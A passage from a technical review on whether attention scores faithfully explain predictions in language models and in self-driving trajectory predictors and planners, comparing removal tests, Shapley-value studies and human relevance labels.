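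Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that the remainder may not be a set of positive shares that add up to 1, and proposes a different correction that keeps the weights as shares. Both corrections deal with weights that cannot affect the output, so neither shows which of the remaining weights affected it most.

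### The dispute in language processing

Researchers who study language models debated these problems several years before they appeared in the driving literature. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

Most of Jain and Wallace's models used a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so each word's hidden state contains information about the words around it. An attention layer then combined these states. For each word, they measured the gradient and the change in the output when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between attention and the effect of deletion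 was about 0.30. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

The second test shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text. It also included a search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. The search found such alternatives for many texts. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words identify the condition and the prediction depends on them.

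In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, ignoring earlier processing in the network. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's classification changed. On four datasets, removing the item with the highest weight changed the classification in roughly 8% to 12% of cases where removing a random item did not. The opposite was much rarer. But in at least 84% of cases, neither removal changed the classification.

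They then removed items in order of either gradient or attention weight until the classification changed. For every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. They accepted the correlation results, but objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and altered them separately for each text, so nobody had shown that a trained model would produce the alternatives. They also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

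They proposed four tests of their own:

- They retrained the models with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets the score fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both datasets because a model that doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything.
- They retrained the same model from different random starting points to see how much weights vary without anyone trying to change them. On the diabetes records, the weights for patients without the condition already varied widely.
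- They took weights from a trained model and imposed them on a simple network that sees one word at a time. On film reviews this network scored 0.905, compared with 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained whole models to copy the original predictions while using different weights. On film reviews such a model matched the original's accuracy with substantially different weights, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

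When Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed weights from the deliberately different models on the simple network, its score on film reviews fell to 0.700, worse than with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter for the task. That doesn't show that the original model relied on those words, and the deliberately different models are evidence that similar predictions can come from quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

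Later work on the general question largely supported the critics. Kobayashi and colleagues and Abnar and Zuidema identified specific quantities that raw weights omit, and Biccari and colleagues now assume that weights are not, in general, faithful explanations. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that anyone who uses weights to explain a model's reasoning must check them against the model's actual behaviour. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where weights do match other measures of importance. In their experiments, showing people the weights did not help them to trust and rely on the model appropriately.

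The 2019 experiments also support the narrower conclusion that weights are a much better guide to influence when each token still represents one input, which both sides could accept. Results from Jain and Wallace's simple encoder and Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder support this, as do those from the first layer of Abnar and Zuidema's network.

### Which arguments apply to road scenes

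Mixing is often less of a problem in trajectory predictors than in the text models. In the common three-stage design, the history encoder processes each road user separately, so each token represents one road user at the first interaction layer. A model with only one such layer avoids most of the mixing, unless road users have already exchanged information through the map. LaneGCN has two layers of attention between road users, which is enough for the bus example to occur, and PlanT 2.0 has eight.

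The argument about non-unique weights is weaker for models with one token per object. PlanT 2.0's hidden states have 512 entries, or 64 per head if its eight heads share them equally. It uses 31 tokens for the map, route, speed limit and output, so a scene would need more than 33 other objects for the tokens to outnumber the entries per head. By comparison, the film reviews averaged 179 words and the anaemia records 2,188. The argument is stronger for models that give each past position its own token, since 20 road users with 11 positions each make 220 inputs.

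Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that alternative attention weights that produce the same output are especially easy to find when that output is a single number, as in a choice between positive and negative. For a predictor that outputs six paths, the alternative weights must keep many more numbers constant. But a path has no obvious equivalent of a changed classification, so an experimenter has to decide how many metres of change count as influence.

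In any road model that uses softmax, the attention weights must also add up to 1. This may be more misleading than in text, because road scenes in which no neighbour matters are common, such as a road with only a few parked cars. The target's own track is also a bigger problem than anything comparable in the text experiments, because a car's current motion predicts its next few seconds better than any single word in a film review predicts the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights is therefore especially useful here. Liang and Zhao's taxi model would probably have failed it, since it lost almost no accuracy without its attention mechanisms.

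Measuring influence by deleting inputs is easier when the inputs are whole objects, because a street with a cyclist removed is usually still a plausible scene, while a sentence with a word removed is often broken. But if the car has already braked for the cyclist, the edited scene contains a car slowing down for no visible reason, and the training data may contain few such scenes.

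## Removing road users to test attention scores

If attention scores measure influence, removing the road users with the highest scores should change a model's output most. Two studies from 2022 concluded that attention scores in driving models identify the road users who matter, but a third, from November 2026, concluded that they do not. The studies used different models, but much of their disagreement comes from what each one compared the scores with.

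### Correlations in a trajectory predictor

Hazard and colleagues, at the self-driving company Motional, ran the only one of these tests that used a trajectory predictor. They trained LaneGCN on nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving, and had it predict the self-driving car's own path over the next 8 seconds in 2,000 randomly selected scenes. They used this path as a stand-in for a plan. A neighbour's attention score was the normalised length of the vector it added to the car's hidden state in the last attention layer.

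The researchers removed the neighbour with the highest score and measured the distance between the old and new predicted paths. They repeated this with the second- and third-ranked neighbours, and then with all neighbours removed at once. They also recorded how much each removal changed the prediction error.

| Neighbour removed | Correlation of score with change in path | Correlation of score with change in error |
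|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.477 | 0.228 |
| Second highest | 0.341 | 0.116 |
| Third highest | 0.211 | 0.044 |
| All neighbours | 0.200 | 0.040 |

The correlation of 0.477 means that removing the top neighbour tended to change the path more in scenes where that neighbour had a higher score. A straight-line relationship would account for about 23% of the variation (0.477 squared). The paper prints an R² of 0.128 beside it, and the R² values in the other rows do not match the squared correlations either, so the correlations are the figures to rely on. The correlations with error are much lower, because removing a neighbour can change a forecast without making it worse.

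These correlations all compare one scene with another. They don't show whether the top-ranked neighbour in a scene has more influence than the second-ranked one, which is what a reader of an attention map wants to know. A lower correlation means only that the score tracks the size of the change less closely, so the falling correlations don't establish Hazard and colleagues' conclusion that the model gives more attention to the most important neighbours. Removing the third-ranked neighbour could change the path just as much, on average, as removing the first. Low-ranked neighbours also have low scores, which leaves less room for variation and by itself lowers a correlation. In at least half of the scenes, the third-ranked neighbour scored below 0.1.

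A few scenes may also have had a large effect on the result. Most removals moved the predicted path by less than 3 metres, but some moved it by as much as 20. Hazard and colleagues attribute some of the largest changes in direction to cases where the model's most likely path switched to another branch of a fork or to a lane change. If two paths are almost equally likely, a slight change in confidence can reverse their ranking and produce a jump of many metres. Comparing all the predicted paths and their confidences would avoid this problem.

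The scores were highest, on average, for vehicles directly ahead. Those vehicles would probably also have the most influence, so a ranking by position might have produced a similar correlation, but Hazard and colleagues did not test one. Their result is still the best direct evidence that attention scores carry some information about influence in a trajectory predictor. The score they tested includes the lengths of the added vectors, and a plain attention weight might do worse.

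### A rule-based driver that sees only one vehicle

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) presents a transformer that plans a car's path in CARLA, a driving simulator. The transformer learned by imitating an expert, a rule-based program with access to other vehicles' exact positions and actions. The expert works out where every vehicle will be and brakes if one would collide with its car. Only one vehicle at a time causes the expert to brake, and the researchers based their test of attention on this.

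The researchers first ran PlanT on the current scene without letting it drive. For each vehicle, they added up the attention weights from every layer and head for the token that produces PlanT's path. The expert then drove while seeing only the vehicle with the highest total. The result is its driving score as a percentage of its score when it sees every vehicle. Renz, Chitta and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for PlanT* defines the driving score as the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

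The expert kept 96.82% of its driving score with the vehicle ranked highest by PlanT's attention, compared with 29.13% with the nearest vehicle. Renz and colleagues also built PlanCNN, a convolutional planner that receives the same information in image form. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so they erased one vehicle at a time from the image and ranked the vehicles by how much PlanCNN's planned path changed. The expert kept 82.83% of its score with the vehicle ranked first by this method.

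Some of the example scenes are more impressive than the attention maps discussed earlier. When PlanT was merging, its highest score went to a moving vehicle approaching from behind. In another scene, two nearby vehicles were pulling away quickly, and the highest score went to a more distant vehicle that PlanT would have hit without braking. The scores also failed in some scenes, including one where the highest score went to a vehicle close behind and the scores missed the relevant one.

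Renz and colleagues concluded that attention makes PlanT more explainable than PlanCNN, a convolutional planner. But they also ranked the vehicles differently for each planner, using attention for PlanT and removal for PlanCNN. PlanCNN's lower result could mean that removal is a poor way to find the important vehicles. It could equally mean that removal correctly showed that PlanCNN relies on the wrong vehicles. Ranking PlanT's vehicles by removal too would have distinguished between these explanations and shown directly whether PlanT's attention matches its behaviour.

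The nearest vehicle is also a weak baseline. It is often behind or beside the car, and an expert that can see only that vehicle will drive into the one in front. The nearest vehicle ahead, or a rule that combines distance with direction, would be a stronger baseline. The scene with the two departing vehicles suggests that PlanT's attention would still have some advantage, since choosing the right vehicle there requires taking speed into account.

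### Removing every object from 80,000 scenes

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared attention with object removal in a single planner, PlanT 2.0, which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained on about 500,000 scenes driven by a newer rule-based expert. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez generated more than 80,000 simulated scenes, each a single moment in traffic. For each scene, they ran the planner once with all objects present, then once more for each object with that object removed.

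They measured two changes. The first, Δv, is the change in planned speed, which PlanT 2.0 sets by the gap between the third and fourth of its predicted positions. The second, ADE, is the average distance between matching points on the two planned paths. An object's relevance is

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

and an object counts as relevant if R is above 1. Suppose that removing a slow car raises the planned speed from 6 to 9 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 metres. The two ratios are 1.5 and 0.2, so R is 1.5 and the car is relevant. If the planned speed had risen only to 7.5 m/s, R would be 0.75 and the car would count as irrelevant.

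The divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's output changes slightly when the same objects are listed in a different order, although the order has no meaning. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each noise floor at their 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of them exceed.

Attention scores have no such natural cutoff, so the researchers used a threshold called β. They ranked the objects by score and divided each score by the next one down. They then found the first ratio above β and classified the higher-scoring object in that pair, and everything ranked above it, as relevant. With scores of 6, 5, 2 and 1.8, the ratios are 1.2, 2.5 and 1.1. A β of 1.15 selects only the first object, and a β of 2 selects the first two. A β of 3 selects none, because no ratio is high enough.

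Recall is the share of relevant objects that the attention rule selects, and precision is the share of selected objects that are relevant. The table gives both for the score that adds attention weights over all heads and layers, with β set to 1.1, which produced the best overall recall, or 2.0, which produced the best overall precision.

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected | Precision, two objects selected |
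|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | none in the data | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

Attention scores therefore identified the relevant object in most scenes with exactly one, but even in the best case about half of the selected objects were irrelevant. Scores from the last layer alone had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. Rollout, which follows attention through successive layers, had higher precision than the sum but lower recall.

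Lusvarghi and Gozalvez think the high recall on straight roads comes from a tendency to select whatever is directly ahead. PlanT 2.0 learned from an expert that adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front, which may explain this tendency. In one intersection scene, the rule selected a car ahead that was already leaving the junction and missed another that was crossing the planner's path. In a multi-lane scene, two slow cars blocked both lanes, but the rule selected only the one in the planner's own lane.

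These examples suggest that always selecting the nearest object ahead might achieve similar recall and precision, but the study doesn't test this rule. Without that baseline, the table shows that attention is an unreliable classifier, but not whether it contains any information beyond position.

### How the cutoffs affect the result

The recall of about 48% with two relevant objects may be mostly a result of the threshold, rather than of the model missing one of them. If a rule selects only one object, and that object is always relevant, recall is exactly 50%. With β at 1.1, the rule stops at the first score that is more than 10% above the next, so it selects both relevant objects only if their scores are close together or an irrelevant object with a similar score ranks between them. One would therefore expect a recall of about 48% if a relevant object nearly always ranked first and the rule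 usually stopped there. Checking how often the two relevant objects had the two highest scores would show whether the ranking or the cutoff caused the low recall.

Precision also depends on how many scenes have no relevant object. Anything the rule selects in such a scene is a mistake, so precision is zero. Straight roads probably have more of these scenes than intersections do, which would help explain why precision is about half as high on straight roads. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez do not report how many such scenes there are, so the effect is hard to estimate.

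The noise floors are high compared with ordinary driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, as PlanT 2.0's regular speed in one of their scenarios. An object whose removal changes the planned speed by 1.9 m/s, almost a fifth of that, would count as irrelevant if the path stayed the same. The planned path has 20 points spaced a metre apart. If removing an object makes the path drift steadily sideways until it is 3.5 metres away at the far end, roughly the width of a lane, the average displacement is about 1.8 metres. A drift of half a lane gives an average of about 0.9 metres, which is below the noise floor for the path.

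Every object with an influence just under a floor therefore counts as a false positive if attention selects it. The floors have a good justification, since removing one object moves the later ones up in the input, and some of the change after a removal can be due to their new positions. But researchers could reduce this noise, and so measure smaller influences, by running each scene in many random orders, with and without the object, and comparing the averages. They could also report the correlation between attention and R, which needs no cutoff for either.

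Another problem is that the attention score adds up 2 speed tokens and 20 path tokens, whereas relevance is the larger of the two effects. The following invented weights show how this can matter.

| Object | Weight in each speed token | Weight in each path token | Total attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car ahead | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.05 = 2.0 |
| Parked truck | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.15 = 3.2 |

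The truck ranks first even though the tokens that control speed give the braking car five times as much weight as the truck. If the car affects only speed, the combined score hides the weights that would have identified it. A fairer test would compare the speed tokens' attention with Δv and the path tokens' attention with ADE.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also found that relevance separates objects much more sharply than attention does. They divided each relevant object's value by the average value of the irrelevant objects in the scene. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times as high for relevance as for attention. Some of that gap follows from the definitions, because an irrelevant object must have a relevance of 1 or less, and often has almost none, whereas softmax gives every object some attention weight.

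### Why the verdicts differ

The expert in the PlanT test needed only one vehicle, and only at moments when a vehicle mattered. When none did, choosing an irrelevant vehicle did not lower its score, but Lusvarghi and Gozalvez counted every such choice as an error. Their recall of 85% to 98% with one relevant object is compatible with the expert keeping 96.82% of its score, especially because the expert gets a new choice at every time step and can recover from a brief mistake. The PlanT test could not have revealed the low precision that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found.

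Since softmax weights can't all be zero, a good ranking can still produce a bad classification. An attention map may help someone who already knows that the car is braking for another vehicle work out which one, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the car is reacting to anyone.

The tests also differ in that the PlanT test measures whether a vehicle affects the expert's behaviour, while a removal test measures whether it affects the model's. Their results can differ if the model has learned something wrong. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured influence in SparseDrive, a planner that works from camera images, by suppressing its internal representation of one road user at a time. They also used speed, position and type to judge which road users were relevant, meaning that they could physically affect the car. Relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence on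 average as irrelevant ones. In some frames, though, the most influential irrelevant road user changed the plan as much as a relevant one did.

In a frame like that, a faithful attention score would be high for the irrelevant road user, because the planner depends on that road user. The PlanT test would penalise this score, since an expert that saw only that road user might crash. A high result therefore shows that attention picks out vehicles a sensible driver should react to. It does not show that PlanT itself reacted to them, although a planner that drives about as well as its expert probably does so much of the time.

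Asking people which road users matter produces yet another result. For *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) showed 409 short simulated driving videos to 188 licensed drivers. For each video, at least five people drew boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over the car. The researchers then scored several rankings by average precision, which is 1 if every important object ranks above every unimportant one.

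| Ranking | Average precision against human labels |
|---|---|
| Removal test on another planner, LAV | 0.466 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 |
| Nearness to the car | 0.630 |
| Removal combined with simulated changes of speed and lane | 0.710 |

PlanT's attention did much better than nearness in the test with the rule-based expert, but it did worse here. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez nevertheless cite this study as evidence that attention can accurately indicate which objects matter for safety.

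The removal test had the lowest result in the table because the human labelers marked road users who might become dangerous, and many of those have no effect on the current plan. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that stops before an intersection to let the self-driving vehicle pass. Adding this car to an empty road did not change the planned path, yet the human labelers count a car in this position as important. Human labels are a reasonable standard for a warning system, but they can't establish whether an attention map is faithful.

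### What single removals miss

Removal tests have limitations too, and Lusvarghi and colleagues identified an important one five months before two of them published the PlanT 2.0 study. A self-driving car is waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two vehicles approach, either of which would be enough to make it wait. If an experimenter removes one vehicle, the car still waits for the other, so both appear irrelevant in the test.

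Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one child had thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also notes that changing one cause at a time does not change the outcome in such cases.

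To avoid the problem, Lusvarghi and colleagues started with an empty road and added one vehicle at a time. Each of the two approaching vehicles then made the car wait, so both counted as relevant. But this method can miss a vehicle that matters only because another is present. In the multi-lane scene from the PlanT 2.0 study, slow cars blocked both lanes. If the slow car in the neighbouring lane were the only other vehicle on the road, it would probably have no effect on the plan, because the self-driving car could stay in its own lane.

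| Scene | Remove one vehicle | Add one vehicle to an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles approach, and either is enough to prevent the turn | Neither is relevant | Both are relevant |
| Two slow cars block both lanes | Both are relevant | Probably only the car in the same lane is relevant |

The blind spot affects the precision figures for PlanT 2.0. If attention selected one of the two approaching vehicles at the T-junction, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's method would count it as a false positive, although a reader would consider it correct. Queues could cause the same error. If the last car in a stationary queue is removed, the planner still has to stop for the car in front of it, only a few metres later. The study does not report how many such scenes there were, so the true precision may be somewhat higher than the table suggests, or much higher at busy junctions.

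Mueller points out that measuring the size of an effect does not fully solve the problem. If two causes are partly redundant, removing either one has a small effect, which a cutoff then counts as zero. PlanT 2.0's noise floors could have this result. For example, removing one of two crossing cars might raise the planned speed by 1 m/s and removing both might raise it by 8 m/s, in which case neither car would count as relevant by itself.

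Mueller recommends testing combinations and using insertion as well as removal. This is practical for driving planners. A scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs, and Renz and colleagues measured about 11 milliseconds for one run of the original PlanT, which has the same number of layers and hidden size as PlanT 2.0. Removing every pair would take about two seconds per scene, or roughly two days for 80,000 scenes on one graphics card. Larger groups quickly become too numerous to test in full, but pairs would cover the T-junction and many similar cases.

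Removing a road user can also create a scene that the model has never encountered, and its output may change for that reason. Gupta and colleagues found a case where removing a truck made the planner slow down for no good reason. PlanT 2.0 reacts to a construction site only if the usual traffic cones are present, so deleting part of a familiar arrangement can change its output even if the road is still blocked.

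This risk applies to LaneGCN but not to PlanT 2.0. LaneGCN receives past positions, so after a neighbour is removed, the target's track can still show it braking for that neighbour, which can distort the prediction. LaneGCN can also predict continued braking from the track alone, which makes the neighbour's measured influence smaller. PlanT 2.0 receives neither past positions nor its own vehicle's speed, which is one reason why its results may not carry over to trajectory predictors.

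The way a road user is removed can also affect the result. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs, and one of the main differences between them is what replaces the missing input. In a driving model, an experimenter can delete a road user's token, replace it with an average one, move the road user far away, or keep it in place and change what it does next. If a road user has a large influence under only one of these edits, that influence may come from the edit itself.

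## How much predictions depend on other road users

Attention scores can rank neighbours correctly even if all the neighbours together hardly change the forecast. Interpreting the ranking therefore requires knowing how much the forecast depends on neighbours at all.

In October 2021, Makansi and colleagues concluded that trajectory predictions on standard datasets did not depend on other road users at all. By 2026, other researchers were describing nearly the opposite problem, in which predictors react to many neighbours, including some who make the forecast worse.

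### Dividing an error among neighbours

Both conclusions rest on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who earned them together. Here the players are neighbours, and the thing to be divided is the change in prediction error that they cause together. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

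where n is the number of neighbours, S is a group of neighbours that does not include neighbour i, and |S| is the size of that group. The term v(S) is the model's error when it sees only the neighbours in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in error when neighbour i joins the group. The first bracket is a weight, and the sum runs over every possible group, including the empty one.

Suppose a scene has two neighbours, a cyclist and a van, and the model makes these (invented) errors:

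| Neighbours the model sees | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m |
| Cyclist only | 1.2 m |
| Van only | 1.9 m |
| Both | 1.4 m |

With two neighbours, both weights are ½. Adding the cyclist changes the error by −0.8 m in an empty scene and by −0.5 m when the van is present, so the cyclist's Shapley value is −0.65 m, which means it improves the forecast on average. Adding the van changes the error by −0.1 m in an empty scene and by +0.2 m when the cyclist is present, so its Shapley value is +0.05 m, which means it makes the forecast slightly worse on average. The two values add up to −0.60 m, the change in error from adding both to an empty scene.

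Shapley values also handle the T-junction problem, where either of two approaching vehicles is enough to make a car wait. If the error is 2.0 m with neither vehicle and 1.0 m with one or both, removing just one of the two leaves the error unchanged, but each vehicle has a Shapley value of −0.5 m. Calculating exact values is slow because a scene with 20 neighbours has more than a million possible groups. Researchers therefore usually estimate the values by adding neighbours in a sample of random orders.

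A Shapley value for error measures how much a neighbour improves the prediction, which can differ from how much the neighbour changes it. For example, a neighbour who moves the predicted path from one metre left of the true path to one metre right of it has a value of zero, because the error is one metre in both cases.

### Predictors that ignored their neighbours

Doubts about the value of data on neighbours are older than the Shapley studies. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested a rule that assumes everyone keeps walking with their latest speed and direction. On the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings, its average error was 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 for two published neural networks.

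They then trained three versions of each of two networks. Without information about neighbours, the errors were 0.42 and 0.41 metres. With the past tracks of the 12 nearest people, the errors rose to 0.47 and 0.45. Both errors were still 0.44 when the networks received those people's true future positions, so better forecasts of the neighbours would not have helped these networks.

The same work casts doubt on one of the successes of *Social Attention*. Vemula and colleagues' attention model beat a network that ignored other people, but they had given that network absolute positions and had not rotated its training scenes. Schöller and colleagues suspect that the network performed badly because it had memorised the directions people usually walk in the training scenes. In their own tests on one scene, the error of a network with no information about neighbours fell from 1.59 to 0.30 metres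 when they switched to relative motion and rotated the training data.

Makansi and colleagues examined trained models without retraining them. They measured a neighbour's contribution by cutting the link between that neighbour and the target, and the contribution of the target's own past by replacing that past with the track of someone standing still. A model that sees a walking person as stationary will make a large error, so this baseline guarantees a large contribution from the past. The neighbours' contributions do not depend on the choice of baseline in the same way, and they are more informative.

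The researchers took the largest contribution by any neighbour in each scene and averaged these maxima over the dataset, because neighbours differ from scene to scene and averaging each one's value separately would make little sense. They called the result the social interaction score, with positive numbers meaning a better forecast. The score is biased upward, because the largest of several small random values tends to be above zero.

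As another check, they added a random neighbour, taken from a different scene or from another moment in the same scene. A model that uses neighbours sensibly should gain more from the real neighbours than from the random one.

The social interaction score was close to zero on ETH-UCY, nuScenes and the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD), which covers people and vehicles on a university campus. Random neighbours scored almost the same as real ones. In recordings of professional basketball games, real players contributed clearly more than random ones. Cutting all the links at once showed the same pattern. The units differ between rows of this table, so only the two errors within a row are comparable.

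| Model and data | minADE with neighbours | minADE without |
|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN, ETH-UCY | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Trajectron++, ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| PECNet, SDD | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| Trajectron++, SDD | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| PECNet, basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |
| Trajectron++, basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |

The basketball result shows that these designs can use neighbours. Trajectron++'s error rose by 36% without them. Makansi and colleagues also built a variant with a separate link for each neighbour, and its error without neighbours rose by 57% on basketball but did not rise on nuScenes. In one counter-attack, three players and the ball contributed more to the forecast than the target's own past did. Whether a network learns to use neighbours seems to depend on the training data, since recent motion predicts the next few seconds well for pedestrians but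 often not for basketball players.

One of the models, Social-STGCNN, did use neighbours to improve its probabilities slightly. Without them, its distance errors did not change, but its negative log-likelihood rose from −1.05 to −0.95. Makansi and colleagues also point out that a small Shapley value doesn't rule out influence between road users. The model may have failed to learn an influence that exists.

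If removing every link between road users leaves a model's prediction error unchanged, a thick line from target to neighbour in its attention map shows at most how the model routed information.

### Removing road users who should not matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) at Google and Waymo asked people which road users affect a driver, then deleted the others from the scenes. A model that has learned which road users matter should give the same forecast after the deletion.

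The labellers watched 20-second segments from the Waymo validation data, recorded by a self-driving car, and marked every road user whose presence would change how a human driver behaved at any time. Roelofs and colleagues told them to include doubtful cases, because wrongly deleting someone who mattered would spoil the test. Five people labelled each segment, and a road user counted as "causal" if at least one of them marked it. Even so, only 13% of road users were labelled causal on average. These were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were the most likely to be labelled causal.

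These labels are only approximate. Of the road users labelled causal, 24% were chosen by only one labeller. In a queue of cars, the labellers were expected to mark only the car directly in front. A label can also come from a moment outside the 9.1-second window used to test models. All the labels concern the self-driving car, so the experiment tested only forecasts of that car's path.

| Model | minADE, original scene | minADE, non-causal road users removed | Average change per scene, ignoring its sign |
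|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m |

In most scenes, minADE changed by 0.1 metres or less. In a small number it changed by more than a metre, and in a few by as much as 8 metres. The average error rose by less than 0.02 metres for each model in the table, but the last column shows much larger changes in both directions, which mostly cancel in the average. For MultiPath++, the forecast improved in 43% of scenes after the deletions. This cancellation is a reason to be careful with any comparison of average errors with and without neighbours.

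The number of road users deleted also affects the result. Across six models, deleting all the causal road users changed minADE by 0.145 metres per scene on average, and deleting all the others changed it by 0.131 metres, but most scenes contain many more non-causal road users. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers from each group, deleting the non-causal ones changed minADE by only 0.051 metres. The models therefore depended nearly three times as much on the road users that people had marked as causal, though some of that difference may be because those road users were closer to the car.

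Some of the failures have little to do with interaction. With the non-causal road users removed, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that models use other vehicles, including parked ones, to work out where the road is, even though the input includes a map. They also suspect overfitting and the rarity of nearly empty scenes in the training data. If an attention map highlighted a row of parked cars in such a scene, it could accurately show what the model used, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a sign of interaction.

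In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) objected that the labellers had judged road users one at a time, while the test deleted them in groups. In a crowd simulator, they found that deleting more than two people who were each irrelevant on their own often changed what the target did. Some of the changed predictions that count as errors in the Waymo test may therefore be correct. Rahimi and colleagues also criticised the omission of indirect causes, such as a slow pedestrian who makes someone else step into the target's way.

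Rahimi and colleagues used a simulator to run each scene with and without a given person, which showed that person's true effect on the target. They then compared this with the person's effect on each model's forecast. The models' estimates were off by an average of 0.02 to 0.05, in the simulator's units of distance, for people with almost no true effect, 0.33 to 0.72 for people who directly affected the target, and 0.35 to 0.72 for those who affected it indirectly. They conclude that models are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours and that underestimating relevant ones is the larger problem.

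The first half of that conclusion is less secure than the second, because a model that ignored everybody would also make only small errors on people with no effect. Small errors there therefore don't show that a model can distinguish irrelevant people from relevant ones.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, reused the Waymo labels for a harder test. They held back the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal road users, trained on the rest, and hid the non-causal road users in the held-back scenes. Four transformer models had a minADE 23% to 35% higher on the altered scenes than on ordinary ones. But a baseline that receives neither map nor neighbours, and so cannot react to the hiding, also did 6% worse. The held-back scenes are therefore harder even without the hiding, and the test does not separate the two effects. Other researchers use the labels to check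 methods that restrict attention to causal neighbours, as in *Curb Your Attention* (2024).

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

In April 2026, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues published *Super Agents and Confounders*, which used Shapley values to measure how much each neighbour raises or lowers the error of newer predictors, with negative log-likelihood as the error. Neighbours that lower the error are helpful ("super agents"), and those that raise it are harmful ("confounding agents"). The team then ran each model with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones, and with none.

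The table gives the resulting minADE in metres. QEANet and LAformer use nuScenes data and the others use Waymo data, so errors cannot be compared between the two groups. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of the improvement from helpful neighbours that disappears when the harmful ones are also present.

| Model | All neighbours | Helpful only | None | Share of improvement lost |
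|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 59% |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 46% |
| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 3% |
| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 3% |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 25% |

Jost and colleagues write that the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. That is a fair description of QEANet, whose error is only 6% lower with all its neighbours than with none, but not of MTR or EDA. Those models' errors are 20% to 22% lower with all neighbours, and harmful neighbours add almost nothing to their errors.

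The amount of training data may explain part of this contrast. The nuScenes dataset has about a thousand 20-second recordings, while even the fifth of the Waymo data that MTR and EDA trained on contains tens of thousands of scenes. Overfitting would be consistent with this pattern, and Jost and colleagues have more direct evidence of it. When they added neighbours to QEANet's input one by one, from most helpful to most harmful, the harmful ones worsened predictions much more on validation scenes than on training scenes.

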